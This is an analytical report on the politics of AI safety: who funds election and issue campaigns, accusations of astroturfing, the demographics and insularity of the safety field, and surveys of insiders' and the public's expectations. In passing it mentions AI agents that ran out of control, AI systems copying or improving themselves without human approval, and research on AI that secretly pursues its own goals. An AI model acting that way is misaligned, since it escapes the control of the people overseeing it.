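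Voters could easily have missed that AI was the reason for the advertisements. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI. Both networks' advertisements named their affiliates as sponsors, but a viewer would have had to look up each affiliate to learn what its donors wanted.

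### Who started Humans First

Campaigners on both sides accuse their opponents of astroturfing, which means disguising an organisation's campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The accusation against the safety side concerns Humans First, which organised protests against data centres in July 2026 and calls itself a conservative movement.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how the group Humans First began. In 2025 Joe Allen, a conservative writer on technology, met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and that summer they started discussing a new group. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, which then had left-wing and right-wing coalitions. In March one of its strategists told NBC News, for *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, that the Center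 for AI Safety had incubated the group and given it a start-up loan.

Humans First dropped the left-wing half soon afterwards. The Dossier, which had already called the group a front for effective altruists, reported in April that the group's progressive staff would form their own organisation. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, became chair of Humans First. The Dossier took this as proof that the group had been "astroturf all along". It also traced more than $12 million from Coefficient to the Center for AI Safety, and concluded that Humans First's staff were in effect delivering a message that left-wing donors had written.

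The loan and the incorporation are good evidence that the Center for AI Safety helped create the group, but they don't show that donors wrote its message. Allen told NBC that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. The Center for AI Safety denied that effective altruists were using it to plant conservative activists, and wrote that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

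Townhall, a conservative news site, went further and called the group's conservative label a lie. It relied on a Fox News review that found Green Party figures among the organisers of the July protests, several of which drew small crowds. This is weak evidence of a secret left-wing network. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, so protests against them are likely to attract people from both parties.

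"Conservative" fairly describes Kremer and the audience Humans First has sought since April, but "grassroots" is much harder to defend. A strategist answered a reporter's question in March, but that did not inform everyone who saw the July protests. The group could have settled the matter by listing the loan, its size and its current donors on its website.

Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump adviser, told Townhall that the press should correct the record because Humans First was "masquerading as a conservative grassroots movement". He leads Innovation Council Action, which promotes the Trump administration's AI policy and is itself a 501(c)(4) that does not name its donors. His criticism could still be right, but his own organisation does not meet the standard he applied to Humans First.

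### Who drove the backlash of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, attacks on people who warn about AI multiplied on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading them.

Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another linked AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticised METR, the group that had helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but all surged after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay on slowing down.

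Johnston concluded that industry insiders and political groups had produced and amplified much of the backlash. The active accounts included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. He acknowledged that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, that a few critics on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype, and that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings.

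His method is better at showing that industry accounts took part than at showing how much of the backlash they caused. He searched for particular attacks and concentrated on the accounts that made them most often. As an invented example, if such a search found 40 accounts with 200 posts each, and 25 of the accounts had industry ties, those 25 would supply 5,000 of the 8,000 posts, or 63%. If another 20,000 people had each posted one criticism in words that the search missed, the industry accounts' true share of the criticism would be 18%.

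The sorting could also introduce errors, because AI tools can misclassify text, as GPT-4o often did with harms in news articles. Newer models are better, but readers would still need a hand-checked sample to know how often Johnston's tools mistook a joke or a quotation for an attack.

The surge is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay were major news, and people who agreed with them must have posted much more that week too. Shared drafts, payments or instructions would be better evidence that the critics were working together. Without those, the pattern also fits people who dislike regulation, follow each other and were angry about the same essay.

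Johnston has a stake in the answer because he runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies and was among the groups that received legal demands from OpenAI. His stake doesn't invalidate his count, but it does mean that an advocate chose the keywords and the nine categories. Somebody on the other side could use the same method to map the accounts that spread Coxon's warning.

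Most of the organisations Johnston identifies posted under their own names. When Andreessen Horowitz attacks regulation from its own account, readers know who is speaking, even if they don't know that its founders fund a super PAC. The accusation of disguised backing applies only to commentators who hide a connection, and Johnston describes several of those connections as uncertain.

The attacks varied in quality. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published during the backlash, raised a reasonable question about whether the people who define AI's dangers should also be its official referees. But it also criticised METR because its chief executive had supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's findings are accurate.

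### Sacks's accusation and OpenAI's legal demands

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has called the donors and organisations that warn about AI a "doomer industrial complex". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements approvingly. In May 2025 he accepted that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but argued that Anthropic was exaggerating them and had an agenda. That October he accused the company of "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture. By August 2026 he was comparing plans for federal testing of AI models to a "DMV", the office where Americans queue for driving licences.

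His warning about queues is a serious policy argument, because slow approval could delay useful products. The separate "industrial complex" claim is that the people issuing warnings form a single self-interested machine. A few fortunes do pay for much of their work. But PauseAI US accuses Coefficient of serving Anthropic, and MIRI's leaders want to shut down the kind of AI that Anthropic builds, so some people in the supposed machine are trying to stop others in it.

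The label would fit Sacks's own side about as well. Fortune reported that Leading the Future planned to align with his position on regulation, and the network's donors invest in AI companies. But shared interests and money don't prove a conspiracy on either side.

OpenAI made its accusation through the courts in 2025, while Musk was suing the company. It sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and to six other nonprofits that had criticised it. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

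Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's case and that other groups had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, which raised questions about "who was funding them and whether or not there was any coordination". In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), safety groups described both OpenAI's and Sacks's allegations as attempts to intimidate critics.

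OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics, since he was suing it and owned a competitor. Its request about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because a nonprofit's work on a state bill has little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Small organisations also have to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, so receiving one can discourage criticism even if the company sent it in good faith. While OpenAI was demanding to know who funded its critics, its president was helping to fund a network whose nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors.

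### Whether disclosure is equal

Voters can learn much more about who paid for Leading the Future's election advertising than about who paid for Public First's. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. The transfers had reached $24.3 million in the filings Koltai examined later. Anthropic had barred the group from using its gifts to influence federal elections, so if the group complied, this money came from other donors, whom the public can't identify.

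Anthropic's condition also has less effect than it seems to. If Anthropic's money pays for Public First Action's polls, salaries and issue campaigns, the group can send more of its other donations to super PACs.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, said the structure "seems pretty standard". Many political groups do use it, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top issue for AI companies. Transformer's criticism is more credible because its own main funder is on the same side of the debate as Public First Action.

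The industry's side has more undisclosed funding elsewhere. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, had about $50 million in the bank in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That is twice what Public First Action had passed to its super PACs by the last filings before the election, and Build American AI does not have to disclose where any of it came from. It planned to spend millions defending data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, all states with important elections. Such a campaign can influence voters without asking them to support a candidate.

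Tax returns eventually show the public where groups like these spend their money, but not who provided it. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) behind an earlier project of Build American AI's director. In 2022 American Resolve took in $505,000 from undisclosed donors and spent $266,405, three-quarters of it with the political consultancy where the group's founder worked.

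Leading the Future is also less open about its spending than about its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Which side discloses less about its donors depends on the type of spending. Public First is the less open of the two networks about who pays for its election advertising. In issue campaigns, the industry's side has at least as much anonymous money, and Innovation Council Action names no donors. The law allows all of these groups to publish their donors' names.

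## Who sets the AI safety agenda, and who is missing

Critics of AI safety often object to the people in the field as well as to their arguments. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares these people to imaginary drone researchers who share houses with drone company employees and worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. In the analogy, drones are meanwhile hitting passenger jets, and experienced aviation experts can't find work.

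The comparison contains four separate claims: AI safety researchers are a narrow group, they overlook some harms, they have no standing to decide for everyone else, and their conclusions are wrong. Critics often treat these as one claim, but someone could accept the first three and still think AI might kill everyone.

### Who works on AI safety

Nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers, so surveys cover only those who see them and choose to answer. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with rationalists, so the sample probably favoured people at the centre of the community. Most were under 30, and 84% were men. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative.

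MATS, the training programme that began as a student project, reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026. Its *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts how many men, women and non-binary people met the mentors' standard.

Effective altruists regularly survey their own movement, in which AI is one cause among several. For comparison with the wider AI field, the risk database PromptRiskDB reproduces figures from a 2024 paper by Gavin Leech and co-authors.

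| Group | Who answered | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 people, response rate unknown | About 9% |
| MATS applicants, 2026 | 1,373 of 2,210 gave their gender (62%) | 31% |
| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard, 2026 | 107 who gave their gender | 28% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 people, response rate unknown | 26% |
| AI professionals worldwide | LinkedIn data | 22% |
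| Computer scientists with doctorates, North America | Not stated | Under 25% |

The 9% figure for women is an estimate. Berg and colleagues report that 84% of respondents were men and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Both figures can be right only if about 7% of respondents gave another answer or none.

AI safety has roughly the same gender gap as the AI industry, though the gap is wider among established researchers and possibly narrower among newcomers. Across the last four MATS cohorts, 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants met the mentors' standard, so most of the gap exists before MATS reviews applications. The gap was larger among mentors, who choose the research topics. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 12 male mentors for every female mentor, compared with 4 male fellows for every female fellow.

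Figures on ethnicity are patchier. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 75% of respondents were white, down from 88.5% in 2017. The MATS data have too many missing answers and too few people in most groups to show much about race. The wider field is a low standard for comparison, since fewer than 2% of North American computer scientists with doctorates are Black.

Many of these people had an elite education. Almost 80% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 200. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 28% of applicants to the ninth cohort had a doctoral-level education, up from 20% three cohorts earlier. The accompanying summary wrongly describes that share as shrinking. The table shows a fall to 8% in 2026, but that year's column adds up to only 75%, so many of the doctorates may be missing from the data.

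Effective altruists are more geographically spread out than Greenwood's group houses suggest. In the *EA Survey 2024*, 34% of respondents lived in the US, 13.5% in the UK and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Only 5.7% lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most lived outside any major hub. But only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, which have more than four-fifths of the world's population.

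Comparable figures for grantmakers' staff are hard to find. Of the six best-known individual donors to AI safety (Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried), only Tuna is a woman. They come from several countries, but all their fortunes come from technology or cryptocurrency.

### How the field reproduces itself

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors give the fullest account in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They begin with an imaginary American computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of humanity and takes a job building language models. The student eventually realises that the same community has influenced the technology industry, universities, the media and policymakers.

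An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and her co-authors looked for such a culture in four places: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a career adviser can send a student to a forum where people take forecasts of powerful AI seriously. Those forecasts make certain research look urgent, and prizes reward people for doing that research.

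Their evidence shows clearly how the community holds together, but it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because they deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics for others to study. Having an epistemic culture doesn't make AI safety unusual, since other fields, such as physics, have one too. Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp is as much a criticism of AI ethics as of AI safety.

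Hiring makes the field more insular. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger. Donors who ask trusted contacts whom to fund face the same temptation. The article also describes researchers who share offices, homes and partners with people at AI companies or funders. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism comes from inside the field.

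MATS uses a formula to score applicants to its largest type of research. Half of the score is for research skills, and MATS multiplies that half by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. If two applicants both earn 80 for research skills and 70 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience scores 75 overall and the one from a distant field scores 59. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start work at once, but it favours people whose experience resembles that of researchers already in the field.

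Shared beliefs count as well as skills. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate fellows partly on "mission alignment", and MATS treats these ratings as the right benchmark for choosing future fellows. The programme then supplies much of the field. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The response rate was 46%.

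*Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on LessWrong, jokes about a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" in which someone doubles their impact by recruiting "two other people like me". If everyone recruited people like themselves, the field could grow large without becoming more varied.

Urgency is part of the explanation. The description of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, calls AI safety a community propped up by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency". People who think they have two years left won't spend three months on peer review or vetting strangers, so they hear mostly from people who share that belief. But they may be right about the timing, in which case some of the haste is sensible.

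### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind the field

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the ideas are a problem as well as the recruitment. In a 2024 article in First Monday, they argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

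Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the people building AGI and the people warning about it share a dream of a perfected, technological future, and that this dream leads both groups to neglect people whom AI harms now. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with a defined purpose.

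Critics have mostly objected to grouping these movements together. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, responding in 2023 to earlier versions of the idea, compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored left-wing futurists. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that the movements are too different to belong together.

The overlap is real in some cases. Nick Bostrom came to AI through transhumanism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to build a human-level AI before he turned against the idea. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers in academic research on neural networks, so a theory about transhumanists doesn't explain their fears. The engineering argument doesn't depend on this history. A reader who thinks the talk of eugenics is unfair can still ask how anyone would test a machine with no defined purpose, as people who fear catastrophe also do.

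A related complaint is that the public ignored women's warnings about AI for years before listening to famous men. Rolling Stone made this case in a 2023 article about Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and other women who had warned about bias, surveillance and the power of technology companies. When CNN asked Hinton that year about Gebru and others who had spoken out earlier, he said their concerns weren't as existentially serious as his.

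Gebru's departure from Google was international news in 2020, so "ignored" is too strong. But Hinton's departure led governments and broadcasters to ask much bigger questions, even though he was describing something that might happen and she was describing products people already used. His Turing Award and the arrival of ChatGPT explain some of the difference. Sexism may explain some too, though we can't tell how much from comparing two people. Hinton's answer was also a missed opportunity, since he could have defended Gebru's right to criticise her employer without ranking her concerns below his.

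### Testing the four claims

The AI safety field is narrow by most of these measures. Its members tend to be young, male and highly educated, and few are conservatives or come from poorer countries. Its gender balance is similar to the AI industry's, so opponents from technology companies are in a weak position to criticize it on that point.

There is also good evidence that a narrow group can overlook harms. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of the AI community, cites systems that worked badly for people with disabilities and filters that removed the perspectives of LGBTQ+ people from training data. It also cites the best-known case, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of commercial facial analysis software. The software misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned male developers could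 easily have tried it on themselves and thought it worked.

It is harder to show that AI safety researchers neglect such harms because of who they are. Many think others are already working on bias, as the organisers of Britain's AI Safety Summit did. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a definition that counts any project aiming to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, but they point out that the field's researchers often talk as if it were narrower. Under the broad definition, Buolamwini and Gebru's test was AI safety research, and excluding it would mean neglecting part of the field's work.

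Men and women tend to have different opinions about AI. A 2025 Pew survey, reported in WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, found that 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the US. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Berg and colleagues also found differences between male and female alignment researchers, including over whether the work requires an engineering background.

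A narrow group may also make mistakes within its own subject. In 2025 many young researchers went into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. According to Transformer, researchers who study how computers process language were frustrated that the newcomers tended to reinvent existing methods. Other researchers have compared work on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s studies by scientists who badly wanted to believe that apes could use language.

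Surveys can't settle who has standing to set the AI safety agenda, because that is a question about power. Anyone may publish a warning, but deciding how fast companies develop AI, or who inspects them, is different because it affects people who had no say. Transformer reports that AI safety groups long kept the public out on purpose, partly because they feared that attention would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's book helped inspire OpenAI, but groups that deliberately excluded the public can't later claim to speak for it.

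Even perfect demographic balance wouldn't give the group authority, because its members would still have appointed themselves. AI companies have the same problem, since nobody elected Sam Altman or Jensen Huang either. Elected legislators have a much better claim to decide, whichever side persuades them.

The last claim, that a narrow group's conclusions must be false, is the genetic fallacy again. The fear of losing control is older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the catastrophe" of machines becoming dominant. Greenwood's superintelligent dogs make the fear sound absurd but don't show what is wrong with it. The Pew figures suggest that expert panels with more women would be more worried about AI, although Pew's question wasn't about extinction.

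### Why agreement among similar people counts for less

Sameness does weaken agreement as evidence, because experts who have all read the same forum may all have made the same mistake.

Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose each expert's estimate has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If one expert's error has a variance of V, the average of n experts has a variance of V × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent experts has a variance of V ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

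m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts with r = 0.5, m is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two.

| Correlation (r) | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between members is r, the group can never be worth more than 1/r independent experts, however many people join. Adding outsiders helps much more than adding similar members. Two groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between them, are worth about four independent experts, twice as many as 100 people from a single group.

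Nobody has measured r, the correlation between people's errors, for AI safety researchers, and it would be difficult to do so before anyone knows who is right. People can also agree without sharing errors. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer because they have seen good evidence, and their agreement doesn't make that evidence weaker.

Alignment researchers agree less than they think. Berg and colleagues asked them what they believed and what they thought the community believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. People who overestimate a consensus may keep their doubts to themselves, so outsiders hear more agreement than there is.

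The formula also applies to sceptics. A hundred technology investors who own shares in the same companies, listen to the same podcasts and dismiss the risk in the same words may also provide only about two independent opinions. The same may be true of a hundred academics from one department who dismissed the subject as science fiction in 2015. A newspaper that wanted useful evidence from four experts would do better to choose people from different countries and disciplines than to balance two members of one close-knit group with two of another.

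### What Anthropic's staff expect, and what the public expects

Some of the clearest evidence of a gap between insiders and everyone else comes from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with US adults in August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll with mostly the same questions.

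| What people expected | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers |
| AI able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI can already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. But nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, while no more than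 2% of staff did.

They also reasoned similarly about jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the main disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Staff were optimistic about their own employer, however, and 95% expected Anthropic's workforce to grow within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

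Differences in method affect the comparison. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, explains that the public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12–21% who did so on each question. Counting them would reduce the 39% to 31–34%, so the published gap is probably too small. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the figure for Nobel-level discoveries had risen to 44%.

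Experience with AI accounts for part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. But 96% of Anthropic's staff thought so. They may know more, because they see models before the public does. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to work there, and Anthropic published the results a month before selling shares whose price depended on such expectations. The survey can't separate these explanations.

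The staff's agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share an employer and many sources. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers would make 1,334 people only about as informative as ten independent respondents. The public's answers are correlated too, because millions of people get their ideas about AI from the same news stories.

The survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how workers will fare, but it didn't measure fear of catastrophe. It matters here because Dario Amodei's case for slowing down depends on a forecast of very fast progress that most Americans don't yet share, even though majorities already favour restrictions.

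### Support from outside the field

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Well over 100,000 people have signed.

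This list is good evidence against the complaint that only a Bay Area clique wants limits on AI. It is much weaker evidence of the danger, because most signatories have no special knowledge of AI and many will have relied on the same few scientists. People could also sign without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

Others support limits on AI for their own reasons. In September 2026 Bannon joined Senator Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Texas Public Radio reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. The Writers Guild of America, whose members feared for their work, went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how film and television studios use AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 document on AI, discusses work, truth and human relationships, as well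 as existential risk, mainly from autonomous weapons.

Ordinary Americans also have different priorities from AI safety researchers. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and rogue AI the least common, at 27%. So the coalition for restricting AI is much broader than the group that fears extinction, and campaigners shouldn't assume that all its members share that fear.

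Scientists outside the US and UK provide better evidence about the risk itself. In March 2024 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement in Beijing with Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell. They called for "red lines" that AI development should not cross, including AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Yao, like Hinton and Bengio, has won the Turing Award, and he works in China, so he probably doesn't depend on the same donors or social circle. However, the signatories had been meeting to discuss the subject, so their views weren't fully independent by then.

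Public opinion on AI varies by country. Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned 81,000 people in 159 countries, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* reports that those in India, Brazil and Israel were largely positive, while Germans, South Koreans and Britons were more sceptical. The participants already used Claude and agreed to be interviewed, so they probably liked AI more than others in their countries did. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people in poorer countries would want AI development to slow down.

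### Attempts to widen participation

Many people in AI safety accept the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 experts, included a question about the community's mistakes. According to Transformer, the experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and "being too insular". In a survey by Berg and colleagues, more than 55% of researchers thought alignment should draw on more disciplines, although they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea. Proposals to hire historians or trade unionists, for example, may therefore meet less resistance than expected.

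In 2026 MATS replaced separate reviews for each research stream with a central process that hid some information about applicants from reviewers. That year 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard, compared with 8.1% of men and 8.4% of women across the previous three cohorts. Differences this small could easily be chance, and MATS changed how it measured the outcome partway through. Women who applied were already meeting the standard about as often as men before the change, so there was little gap for blinding to close.

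Persuading different people to apply looks more promising. Women's share of MATS applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31% over four cohorts. MATS can't tell whether its efforts caused the rise or more women became interested in AI safety anyway. It could help answer that question by recruiting beyond the usual forums and recording where each applicant heard of the programme.

Outside review would bring in criticism without changing who gets hired. Transformer argues that when the AI safety field built its own system for publishing research, it gave up some of the scrutiny and public trust that universities provide. Marius Hobbhahn objects that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Researchers could publish at once and pay reviewers from other fields to respond afterwards, which would cost money but add very little delay.

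Members of the public can also take part directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic still decided whether any product would use the public's principles.
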